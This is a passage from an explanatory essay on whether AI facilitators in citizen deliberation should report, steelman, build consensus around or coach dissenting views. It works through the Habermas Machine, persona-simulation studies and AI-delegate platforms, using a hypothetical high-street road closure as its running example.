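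The choice of groups matters most because, as Curto and colleagues put it, "a missing voice cannot be recovered downstream". If the model leaves out the parallel road, later debate will not bring it in. They also warn against treating the output as a consultation with the population. *AGORA* (2026), which describes simulated stakeholders for transit planning, likewise does not claim that its agents behave like real people. Its goal is to test how sensitive the results are to changes in the set-up.

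Such warnings are justified. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked four models from 2023 to speak as members of 16 American demographic groups. They compared the answers with those of 3,200 people, some describing their own group and others imitating a group they did not belong to. For several groups, the models sounded more like the imitators than like actual members. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned that it could not fully see "the images of crowds at the border". This is probably because online text rarely identifies its author, so passages that name a group often come from outsiders.

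The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards the most likely text. The lack of variation is particularly bad for outlier views. If one household on the parallel road runs a café and would welcome the traffic, a model playing a typical resident will probably not mention that view.

Newer models have not solved the problem. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) put eight policy questions to 640 Korean personas, mainly using GPT-6-sol, and compared the answers with national surveys. Within demographic groups, the share of personas choosing a given position differed from the share in the surveys by 29 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons, the surveys showed one group favouring a position more than another. The personas got the direction right in 49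 of these and wrong in 51, with ten ties. On the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of options 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people. Adding a life story to each persona's demographic details did not change the average gap, and none of the five other models tested got most of the directions right.

When the personas debated in groups of six, between 35% and 50% changed sides. But the groups ended up with nearly the same balance of opinion when the personas could not see one another's contributions, so most of the movement did not depend on persuasion. The debates did nearly double the number of distinct reasons the personas gave. Jang and colleagues therefore suggest using such simulations to find arguments and perspectives, not to stand in for a real public.

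On the high street, a persona could usefully prompt the facilitator to ask where the traffic will go. The facilitator could not then report that residents of the parallel road oppose the closure, because it has no evidence that they do. It could report that nobody from that road sat on the panel, which is true and tells the council whom to ask. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorist Suzanne Dovi argues that representation always makes some people absent as well as making others present. A report that names the people it leaves out at least lets readers see who is absent. Salkin allows outsiders to speak for a group in some circumstances, for instance when its members cannot get into the forum or would be in danger if they spoke, but neither applies to these neighbours, whom the council could visit in an afternoon.

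### Articulate members and prior approval

Bare reporting favours people who write well. The council will immediately understand the familiar argument from the three members worried about trade, but it may laugh at the front-door message if it is quoted exactly. The trade camp still has an advantage even though the facilitator has applied the same rule to everyone. Aikin and Casey accept that underrepresented groups have a claim to be heard and that improving their arguments can help. Salkin also sees a case for letting an outsider speak for a group when the audience would predictably find its own members less credible.

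Defenders of reporting can say that clarification deals with much of this. Once clarified, a comment such as "The council has no right to shut the road, because it only looks after it" does not sound silly. Any weakness that remains is in the reasoning, and they think the council is entitled to see how strong residents' reasons are. This standard is hard on a resident who had ten minutes to write and no one to discuss the issue with.

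Prior approval lets the facilitator help without speaking for someone who hasn't agreed. The facilitator shows the dissenter a stronger version, with the changes marked, before anyone else sees it. The objector could accept the implied premise, strike out the legal maxim and refuse the new conclusion. Salkin's test for treating someone as a spokesperson requires the spokesperson's willingness and the group's authorisation, and approval would supply both at once because the objector is a group of one. It also fits the theorist Michael Saward's view that the people represented should have the final say on claims made about them. With approval, the facilitator could go as far up the ladder as the objector liked.

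The weakness is that people approve text that isn't really theirs. Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to an AI model. Extensive use of the model was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. Heavy users were also more likely to say the essay was not in their own voice, yet they handed it in. They chose how much to rely on the model, so some may have already cared less about the essay. But a tired objector, flattered by a fluent paragraph, might approve it for similar reasons.

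The objector might also come to believe the stronger version because they read it. Saward and other constructivist theorists hold that representing people's views partly creates those views. This need not be a problem, since people often adopt arguments from friends and newspapers, but the council should know if it happened. Silence should not count as approval, because a member who has gone home may never have opened the draft.

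Even if the objector approves the AI's version, that doesn't help the member who answered the original message. To be fair to that member, the report should print the original objection, the reply, and then the approved version, with a note that the AI helped write it. The other eleven members also need a chance to answer the new version before it goes to the council.

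## The case for building common ground

A council that receives one resident's original objection, the reply to it and an approved second version still has to work out what the panel of twelve recommends. Some people therefore think an AI facilitator should look for a statement that nearly everyone on the panel can accept. The lone objector would get no separate case in the report, but would influence the shared text by criticising drafts.

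Supporters of building common ground point out that people need some agreement before they can act together. They can also argue that a joint text helps a dissenter more than a separate one. If a councillor reads that one member of a twelve-person group objects, they can dismiss the objection because the other eleven don't share it. A request that all twelve have accepted is harder to ignore. Dissenting is also easier this way, because the objector only has to say what is wrong with a draft, not win an argument.

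Suppose the facilitator's first draft for the high street reads:

> We support closing the high street to cars for a trial period. Some of us worry about trade, so the council should measure the effect on shops before it makes the closure permanent.

The objector complains that this still lets the council shut the road. The facilitator revises it:

> Most of us support closing the high street to cars for a trial period, and the council should measure the effect on shops. We disagree on whether the council has the right to close a public road. The council should tell residents what gives it that right before any trial starts.

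The eight who want the closure give up very little, and the request about shops stays in. The objector still thinks a closure would be wrong, but might accept this as a fair account of the panel's views.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine produces statements of this kind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Group members never talk to one another. Instead, the machine works like a mediator who visits each party in a separate room and then proposes something they might all accept.

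In most of the experiments, groups of about five people went through these steps:

1. Each member spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. A generative model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second model, the reward model, reads one member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the 16 candidates. It does this for every member.
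4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine runs steps 2 to 4 several times, so that members have several winners to compare.
5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's favourite.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the favourite.
7. The machine writes new statements that take the critiques into account, selects among them as before, and the members rank them.
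8. The members choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind published in 2022. The team trained the generative model on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly. The reward model, which is much smaller, learned from earlier participants' rankings. It gives each statement a score $r$ for a particular member, and the training adjusts the scores so that they predict which of two statements the member would prefer:

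$$P(\text{member prefers } A \text{ to } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

Steps 3 and 4 amount to a simulated election, with the reward model's outputs as the votes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed. The designers learned this from ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what gets worse.

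Much therefore depends on whether the reward model predicts each member's preferences correctly, and an outlier's are probably the hardest to predict. The 2026 paper warns that the model may misinterpret people who struggle to put their views into words. If it interpreted the front-door message as a complaint about parking, it might predict that the objector would be happy with a promise of more spaces. A candidate statement about the council's rights could then lose the simulated election, and the objector would never see it. The designers suggest letting members see and correct the predictions.

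### The Schulze method

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time. Suppose the panel has only three statements to rank: close the street for good, close it for a trial summer, or leave it open. Five of the eight supporters want it closed for good. The other three want a trial first, and would rather leave the street open than close it for good without one. The three who worry about trade want it left open, and they like the trial least because shops could not plan around it.

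| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five supporters | Close for good | Trial | Leave open |
| Three cautious supporters | Trial | Leave open | Close for good |
| Three worried about trade | Leave open | Close for good | Trial |
| The lone objector | Leave open | Trial | Close for good |

Permanent closure beats the trial by 8 votes to 4, and the trial beats leaving the street open by 8 to 4. But leaving it open beats permanent closure by 7 to 5, so every statement loses to one of the others.

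The method gets out of the circle by counting indirect wins. A path from statement $X$ to statement $Y$ is a chain of head-to-head wins that starts at $X$ and ends at $Y$. The path is only as strong as its weakest win, and $p(X,Y)$ is the strength of the strongest path:

$$p(X,Y)=\max_{\text{paths from }X\text{ to }Y}\;\min_{\text{wins on the path}}\;(\text{votes for the winner})$$

$X$ finishes above $Y$ if $p(X,Y)$ is greater than $p(Y,X)$. The path from permanent closure to leaving the street open goes through the trial, and both wins on it have 8 votes, so its strength is 8. The path back is a single win with 7 votes, so permanent closure finishes above leaving the street open. It also finishes above the trial, by 8 to 7, so it wins.

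The designers chose this method partly because similar statements do not split the vote, which matters when a model has written 16 of them. They also wanted a rule that is hard to manipulate through tactical voting, according to *habermas machine*, a LessWrong explainer that draws on the supplement to the 2024 paper.

However, the method does not protect minorities. A statement that more than half the members rank first always wins, no matter how much the rest dislike it. If all eight supporters had put permanent closure first, the other four could have ranked the statements in any order without changing the result. The objector depends on the generative model writing a candidate that addresses their concern, and on enough supporters preferring it to a blunter one. Tessler and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that designers can choose a different rule. Some rules favour minorities more, such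 as the proportional veto core, which lets any part of a group block a share of the options proportional to its size.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the human mediators' statements, but participants still agreed with the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

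A further 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions also judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective than those by briefly trained amateurs. They found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view, which is what matters most to an outlier.

There is good evidence that members' critiques changed the statements in ways the group liked. In the three main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. People may like a text more simply because they worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine wrote some of the new statements without using them. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

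Groups also became less divided. The researchers subtracted the percentage of members on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scored 60. This score rose by about eight points on average. In the first main experiment, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions with no mediator, and their views moved no closer together. Human mediators' statements seemed to reduce division about as well as the machine's did, at least when the group had preferred the human's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

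If the aim is agreement, the comparison counts somewhat against a facilitator that only reports what people said. But agreement may not be good for a group if its dissenters have simply given in. The majority grew more often than the minority did, in 29–32% of discussions compared with 20–26%, depending on the experiment.

Some evidence suggests that this was not mere conformity. Members wrote in private, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. People who saw more statements that leaned towards the majority did not move further in that direction. But a dissenter who reads a statement beginning "We believe" also learns what the others think, and some may have changed their answer because they realized they were outnumbered. The experiments cannot distinguish this from persuasion by good arguments.

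Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people from the British population, in three weekly sessions in the spring of 2023. Division fell by a similar amount. Many groups separately discussed the same nine questions, and on five there was some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction. For example, the share of people who wanted to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change.

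### How much weight the minority had

The researchers also measured how far each side pulled the group statement towards its own position. They used a program that turns a text into 768 numbers, similar to the one that picked out unusual opinions about tariffs. For each question, they ran the program on a plain "yes" answer and a plain "no" answer and drew a line between the results. Every opinion and group statement then had a score $s$ for its place along this line. Finally, they used a regression to find the mixture of members' scores that best predicted the score of the group statement:

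$$s_{\text{statement}}\approx\sum_i w_i\,s_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of member $i$'s opinion and $w_i$ is the weight of that opinion in the statement. The minority's total influence is the sum of its members' weights.

Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their weight in the first round of statements was proportionate, at 0.29. In the revised statements it rose to 0.36. The researchers think the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority. Since groups generally preferred the revised statements, most members of the majority seem to have accepted the change.

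This is encouraging for dissenters, but the line measures only where a text falls between yes and no. On the high street, the trade camp and the lone objector would both be near the "no" end. A statement that focused on parking and never mentioned whose road it is could still score as if it gave the four of them their full weight. The regression can therefore show that dissenters moved a statement towards their position, but not that the statement included any particular reason of theirs. The scores are also only a rough guide to any one text. For individual opinions, they correlated at 0.64 with the positions people had chosen on a rating scale.

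An average can also hide how a particular dissenter fares. The LessWrong explainer reproduces a session in which five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsion but mostly opposed it, and proposed that the government encourage people to vote without forcing them, an idea none of the five had suggested. The critiques led to only minor changes. Four members ended up opposing fines for not voting. The fifth, who had stopped taking part by the critique stage, still disagreed. One session is weak evidence, but a dissenter who leaves early cannot benefit from the extra weight that critiques bring.

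The minorities in these experiments were also large for outlier views. One person is 20% of a group of five but a tiny fraction of a large consultation. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues worry that a machine seeking endorsement from many people might produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the tables' statements ten at a time. This would make each step easier to check. But a view with one supporter at every table, 100 in all, could lose at every table and never reach the second round.

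### Helping the least satisfied member

An earlier version of the system could be set to favour the member who disagreed most. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had a reward model predict how strongly each member would agree with each of 16 candidates. Instead of holding an election, they combined the predictions into a single number called a welfare function:

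$$W^{\,1-\alpha}=\frac{u_1^{\,1-\alpha}+u_2^{\,1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{\,1-\alpha}}{n}\qquad(\alpha\neq 1)$$

Here $W$ is the statement's score for the whole group, $n$ is the number of members and $u_i$ is member $i$'s predicted agreement. When $\alpha$ is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ increases, lower values of $u_i$ get more weight, and in the limit only the lowest one counts. The paper calls this extreme "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for choosing whatever is best for the worst-off.

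The two extremes can select very different statements. Suppose eleven panellists rate one statement 6 out of 7 and the objector rates it 1, while all twelve rate another statement 4. The first statement has the higher average, 5.6 to 4, but the Rawlsian rule selects the second because its lowest score is 4 rather than 1.

In the experiments, however, the choice of rule did not reliably change average agreement or the agreement of the most dissatisfied member. Bakker and colleagues note that choosing by the average had already raised the lowest score as well as the mean. Another possible reason is that the candidate statements were too alike, since a rule can pick a statement the objector would accept only if the model has written one.

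In another test, the researchers sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the resulting statement less than the others did, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, though they thought it just as well written. This is more direct evidence that the machine was using what particular people had written, and not just producing statements that anybody would like.

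The 2022 results also complicate the claim that the simulated election contributes most to the system's success. Training the model on highly rated statements increased agreement by 0.40 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, while choosing the best of 16 candidate statements added only 0.12. The later system had a different selection rule and more training data, so each finding may be right for its own system. But someone designing a new system should not assume that a good voting rule can make up for poor candidate statements.

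### Newer models and a public platform

These results all come from old models. The designers did compare their small reward model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger Google model from 2024, and the small one predicted people's rankings better. But they had trained it for that task and had only given Gemini instructions. Models have improved so much that this comparison is a poor guide to what a current model could do.

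The charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues used newer models, and its AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. It is not a replication, because the facilitators joined a live chat instead of drafting group statements. Groups also had little room to improve, since the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after the first chat. In the transcripts, facilitators often repeated one person's unusual proposal for dividing the money and set it out neatly. This may have accidentally given outliers influence by making their proposals look more legitimate and giving the others a figure to start from.

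*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) applies the Habermas Machine's approach to a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion for them and ranks the candidate statements. The site then combines the rankings using the Schulze method to pick a winner. Any agent can add a candidate statement if it thinks an important position is missing, so someone with an outlier view does not have to rely on a central model to write one. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

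Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. The site's own method scored highest for representing the participants, but its statements were vague and scored only about 2 out of 5 for whether a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific were easier to act on, but the judges disagreed about whether they represented people. Judging from the participants' point of view, one judge preferred them to an ordinary summary 26% of the time and the other 87%, so these ratings need checking with real users. A trade-off between representing everyone and being specific is still plausible. For example, the objector and the eight supporters could all endorse a statement that the council should "respect everyone who uses the high street", because it wouldn't commit anyone to anything.

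Nobody made the site's users comment on drafts, and only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran there ever revised an opinion that their agent had submitted. In the Habermas Machine's experiments, participants were paid to write critiques at a set time, and minorities gained more than their proportional weight only after these critiques. A council that emailed residents a draft and waited for complaints might get very few.

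Outlier views can disappear even earlier if an agent writes the opinion. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those written by agents that had just interviewed their users on the topic, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. If the front-door objector's agent wrote what most people say about high streets, no voting rule could recover the objection.

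### Influence and being heard

Critics of this approach can accept that dissenters influence the text and still object that nobody has listened to them. In the Habermas Machine's procedure, the other eleven panellists would never read the front-door message. They would see a sentence asking the council to explain its powers, and might accept it because they give up nothing by doing so. Nobody would have to explain why a vote can decide what happens to a road that belongs to everyone. The objector might have preferred an open argument about that, even a losing one, to a sentence in the report.

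*Computation and Deliberation*, a BLOG@CACM response to the 2024 paper, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The political theorist Volpe goes further and argues, as Zaghouani reports, that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation.

The designers reply that common ground does not require everyone to hold the same opinion. Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2024 that people may endorse a statement as the fair result of a process even if they disagree with some of it. The 2026 paper adds that a statement can record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. The designers see the machine's text as a proposal that people can criticise or reject. They also accept that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, and suggest that an AI could restate members' opinions to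 one another. In their surveys, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, also think such statements can help a public understand itself, as long as nobody treats them as binding decisions. A council that used the panel's statement this way could still ask the objector to explain their point in person.

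The survey answers support the designers' reply less strongly than they seem to, because people in the charity experiment felt more included without taking part more equally. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related worry in a 2025 letter to *Science*. According to a summary by the philosophy research group MINT, *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they argue that people may trust the machine because they think it is objective, without understanding choices such as how it ranks statements.

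A statement that records disagreement could do more for the objector because it can include their reason, such as "One of us holds that the council only looks after the road, and so has no right to close it." But the experiments mostly produced statements of what "we" believe, and the machine selects whatever it predicts members will rank highly. The sentence about the road would stay in only if enough of the other eleven members preferred a statement that included it.

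## The case for helping dissenters speak for themselves

An AI that steelmans the front-door objection, reports it or works it into a joint statement acts as an intermediary between the objector and the other eleven panellists. Some people think it should instead help each member work out in private what they think and how to say it, then leave the members to present and discuss their opinions themselves.

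With the objector, such an AI would mostly ask questions. The original message left it unclear whether a caretaker may never close a road or may do so if the owners agree. The AI might therefore ask whether anyone could ever have the right to shut the high street. The objector thinks about this and writes a new message to the panel:

> The road belongs to everybody and the council only looks after it. You could shut it if everybody said yes, same as I could let you brick up my front door. But you'd have to ask everybody, and there are only twelve of us.

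The steelman ended with a concession that the road could be closed after an independent hearing, but it turns out that no hearing would satisfy the objector. The eight who want the closure can also now see a weakness in the objector's position. A whole town will never agree, so a council that needed everyone's consent could never close any road. The objector would have to answer that argument in person.

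### What critics object to in machine-made consensus

Support for this approach comes partly from critics of the Habermas Machine, which collects private opinions and returns a group statement. They think the interaction between people is what matters in deliberation, and that the machine removes it.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects above all to how little the participants do. They act alone and only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate the machine's statements. Nobody can defend an opinion to another member or question someone else's. He argues that participants who then change their minds are responding to a text that an algorithm predicted they would find acceptable, not to persuasion by a peer.

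Palomo Hernández also objects that the procedure has to end in an agreed statement. People in a real discussion may realise that their positions are irreconcilable, but a machine built to produce agreement fails if that happens. He thinks its designers misread Habermas, who asks people to enter a discussion open to agreement but calls consensus "unattainable". Habermas also holds that any outcome, and the rules of the discussion, stay open to challenge. In the experiments, however, a language model wrote the questions from the designers' examples, and the designers removed any that seemed likely to attract extremist or offensive comments. Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could use the machine on a question of its own.

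He also complains that the machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them, when deliberation should let people ask what they ought to want. The machine also has no place for the parties, unions and campaign groups through which people usually press their demands. Zaghouani writes that Palomo Hernández and a co-author, Oleart, have argued elsewhere that such technical fixes replace political agency with optimised text.

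In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe makes a milder criticism. He accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, whose moral outlook it includes and how it affects people's autonomy. According to Zaghouani, Volpe thinks people lose autonomy when they cannot contest how a system represents them.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. The machine was not public, so Palomo Hernández worked from its designers' papers, which do allow a group statement to record disagreement. Group statements also contain reasons, so members can learn of one another's arguments by reading them. But the procedure has no step in which members question one another, and a better language model would not add one.

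In a BLOG@CACM response to the machine, Henrik Skaug Sætra says he thinks disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand one another's values, so a system that avoids them loses some of the most useful parts of deliberation. He also criticizes the experiments for not measuring whether participants came to respect or understand their opponents.

None of this is a plan for what AI should do instead, and Palomo Hernández leaves open the possibility that no AI design would help. Revel and Pénigaud offer a more constructive starting point. They set two criteria for any account of what a public wants. People must be able to recognise themselves in it (the mirror criterion), and they must have reflected on what they want amid conflicting values (the reflective criterion). They think most existing tools, including opinion polls and the new language-model systems, do little to meet the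 second criterion. They propose an "AI Reflector" that would question people about their views before summarising them.

### An experiment with an AI coach

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested the questioning part of this idea without the summaries. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, and one also helped design the Habermas Machine. They studied 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three, each of which discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for low-income people), or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

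Participants first read a neutral briefing and gave their opinion. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways, which the researchers assigned at random:

- **AI reflection.** They chatted with a language model about their view.
- **Written reflection.** They answered three questions alone: what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone with a different view might reason.
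- **No reflection.** They watched an unrelated video.

Afterwards each group held a ten-minute text discussion with no AI present. All three members had prepared in the same way.

The researchers told the AI to cover the same topics as the written questions, in replies of two or three sentences. They told it not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the user's opinion, or try to make anyone less extreme. It could raise one competing consideration but not a series of objections. Even this coach put the user's view into its own words once, when it summed up the view in the last two minutes, but only the user saw the summary.

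### How the researchers scored the discussions

Li and colleagues measured quality with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed in 2003 to assess parliamentary debates. The version adapted for online chat scores each relevant message on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0: ignores what others said | 1: responds to it |
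| Level of justification | 0: gives no reason | 3: gives at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to one group's interests | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect for groups | 0: says only bad things about the people affected | 2: says something good about them |
| Respect for demands | 0: says only bad things about others' proposals | 2: says something good about them |
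| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position | 2: seeks common ground on the policy itself |

The front-door objection illustrates the level of justification. "The council has no right to shut the road" would score 0. Adding "because it only looks after it" gives a reason but doesn't explain how it supports the conclusion, so it would probably score 1. Adding the missing link, "and you can't close something to the people it belongs to", would raise the score to 2, and a second complete argument, perhaps about voting, would raise it to 3.

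A language model scored every message three times. The researchers added up the scores for each message and averaged the totals within each group. To check the results, three people also rated each of 108 messages. Their combined totals correlated fairly well with the model's, at 0.70, but their ratings of respect for groups showed almost no correlation with the model's. The model, Google's Gemma 4, had also done the coaching, so its scores might have favoured the style it taught. A second Google model gave similar scores, with a correlation of 0.88 across groups.

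### What the coaching changed

The researchers report effects as Cohen's $d$, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of how much the scores vary:

$$d=\frac{\text{average in one condition}-\text{average in the other}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Groups that had talked to the AI scored higher than those that had watched the video ($d=0.31$) or reflected in writing ($d=0.27$). These effects are modest. About 62% of the AI groups scored above the median video group, where 50% would mean no difference.

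Written reflection had no detectable effect on the discussions, although it used much the same questions as the AI. It also left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did. This supports an old worry that people thinking alone collect reasons for what they already believe. Unlike a list of questions, the AI could follow up on an answer.

The benefit was larger in the 303 groups that contained both supporters and opponents of the policy ($d=0.38$ compared with the video and 0.30 compared with writing). The other 88 groups showed almost no benefit, but they were too few to rule out a gain as large as in the divided groups.

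Before the discussion, people who had talked to the AI also said they understood their opponents' reasons better than people in either of the other conditions did. This is the kind of outcome Sætra wanted researchers to measure. The differences were small (0.16 and 0.17) and no longer statistically significant after the discussion, perhaps because people in the other conditions had learned much the same thing from talking to real opponents.

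### Whether this helps dissenters

A divided group of three often has one person facing two, so the experiment probably included many lone dissenters, but Li and colleagues report no separate results for them. It is unclear whether the outnumbered member argued better or the other two listened more. The positions were also common among Americans, unlike the front-door objection.

The AI raised scores across the whole range of participants, while written reflection mainly raised those near the top. That is promising for people who struggle to put their views into words. On the high street, though, the eight would have the same coach, so the objector's case and the case against it would both improve. Coaching only the objector would give one side an advantage, as steelmanning only one side does.

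The index is also a poor measure of dissent, because it rewards seeking common ground. An objector who says that no closure is acceptable scores zero for constructive politics, while one who suggests closing the road only on Sundays can get full marks. The researchers describe two participants who both strongly opposed live facial recognition. The one who had reflected in writing told the group about police misusing cameras and scored 3.80. The one who had talked to the AI still strongly opposed the technology at the end, but granted that it could help catch criminals and find missing people, and scored 7.40. The second may well have been more persuasive, but part of the higher score came from that concession.

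Coaching could even keep an outlier view from reaching the group. During the seven minutes, 13.8% of the people talking to the AI moved between being for, neutral and against, compared with 7.4% of those writing and 6.4% of those watching the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions had moved about equally far in all three conditions, so the AI seems to have made the changes happen earlier without adding to them. But if the objector drops the front-door argument while talking to a coach before the discussion, the panel never hears it, so the eight never have to answer it. A coach could reduce this risk by suggesting that users tell the group about any view they have just abandoned and explain why.

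People who object to AI that builds consensus should not expect an AI coach to preserve disagreement either. During discussion, the gap between the most extreme members of a group shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale after AI reflection, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. Unlike participants using the Habermas Machine, these members moved closer together by talking to one another.

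### Sending an AI delegate

Unlike a coach, a personal AI delegate takes part in the deliberation so that its user doesn't have to. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a digital representative as an agent whose participation leads to the same outcome as the person's own would have. It also shows that developers can train language models for this role in consensus-finding.

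A delegate representing an outlier can meet this standard too easily. If all eight supporters rank permanent closure first, it wins whatever the objector does, so a delegate that mistook the objector for a keen cyclist would produce the same result as one that represented them perfectly. People with unusual views often take part to put a reason on record, even when they expect to lose, and a test based on outcomes can miss whether the delegate recorded that reason.

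Low and colleagues built Habermolt, a public website where users delegate deliberation to AI agents. Each agent keeps a written memory of what its user has told it. When a user sends the agent to a particular deliberation, it first interviews them on that topic. Otherwise, it runs on a schedule, looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about its user. The agents submit opinions and rankings but do not argue with one another.

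When someone adds a new candidate statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until each agent next runs. That is a reasonable guess for most users but a bad one for someone with strong, unusual views. For example, a statement that the council may close any road would start in the middle of the objector's ranking.

Agents that write from memory tend to sound alike, and this is probably not limited to one model. Low and colleagues found about the same degree of similarity among agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models. Knowing more about the user did not help either, since agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's.

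Each week the site emails users about one thing their agent has done, which another model selects as most likely to misrepresent them. Few users correct anything, though some may have been satisfied. A correction can update the agent's memory, but it does not fix similar mistakes in earlier deliberations. It also doesn't show whether the user is fixing an error or has changed their mind.

Whether this counts as speaking for oneself depends on how the person uses the agent. Someone who answers its questions about the high street, then reads and approves the opinion it drafts, has done something close to dictating a letter. Someone whose agent joined the deliberation overnight has not spoken at all, and may not know it took place. That person still has more control over the agent than a panellist has over the council's facilitator, because they chose the agent and can withdraw what it wrote.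 This control partly addresses the worry about authorisation, but it provides little accountability if nobody checks what the agent wrote.

Delegation also fails the critics' main test more clearly than the Habermas Machine does, because even the four moments of participation can disappear. Deliberation is supposed to change people's minds through an exchange of reasons, and Low and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether it can do so when the people are absent. They also warn that agents that misrepresent their users could distort results while making participation look broad.

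### People who are afraid to speak

Coaching is much more useful to dissenters who don't know what to say than to those who know but are afraid to say it. Schlesinger had already written memos against the Bay of Pigs invasion but feared being thought a nuisance, so seven minutes of good questions from a coach would have added little.

The self-reflection experiment cannot be used to answer this objection because its participants were anonymous strangers who risked nothing by speaking up. Even so, they sent no more messages after AI coaching than after the video.

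Defenders can reply that fear and lack of preparation often go together. Someone who has rehearsed an argument and thought about the likely answers has less reason to expect humiliation. The experiment supports this reply only weakly. After the discussion, participants coached by the AI felt slightly better prepared to talk about the policy than those who had reflected in writing ($d=0.15$), but not detectably better prepared than those who had watched the video.

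Their better reply is that having a machine speak instead also has drawbacks for the dissenter. When Lee and colleagues let junior members pass their dissent through an AI that reworded it, the juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Organisers can also make speaking less risky without changing anyone's words, by collecting first opinions in writing, letting members post under pseudonyms, or keeping a person's boss out of the discussion. Under a pseudonym, the objector could post their own sentences about the road, although in a panel of twelve neighbours somebody might still guess who wrote them.

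These measures suit a residents' panel better than a workplace. A pseudonym cannot protect a trainee who is the only person to have seen a faulty test result, because the content identifies them. They need someone with power over their job to promise that speaking up will not count against them, which an AI coach cannot do.

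## Whether AI summaries leave out minority views

Even when dissenters know what to say and dare to say it, an AI summary of the discussion can leave out their views. How often this happens matters to all four positions. If a model told only to summarise keeps objections like the one about the front door, organisers may need no special rule for outlier views. If it tends to omit them, even a facilitator that should only report what people said will need extra instructions or checks.

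### DeliberationBank

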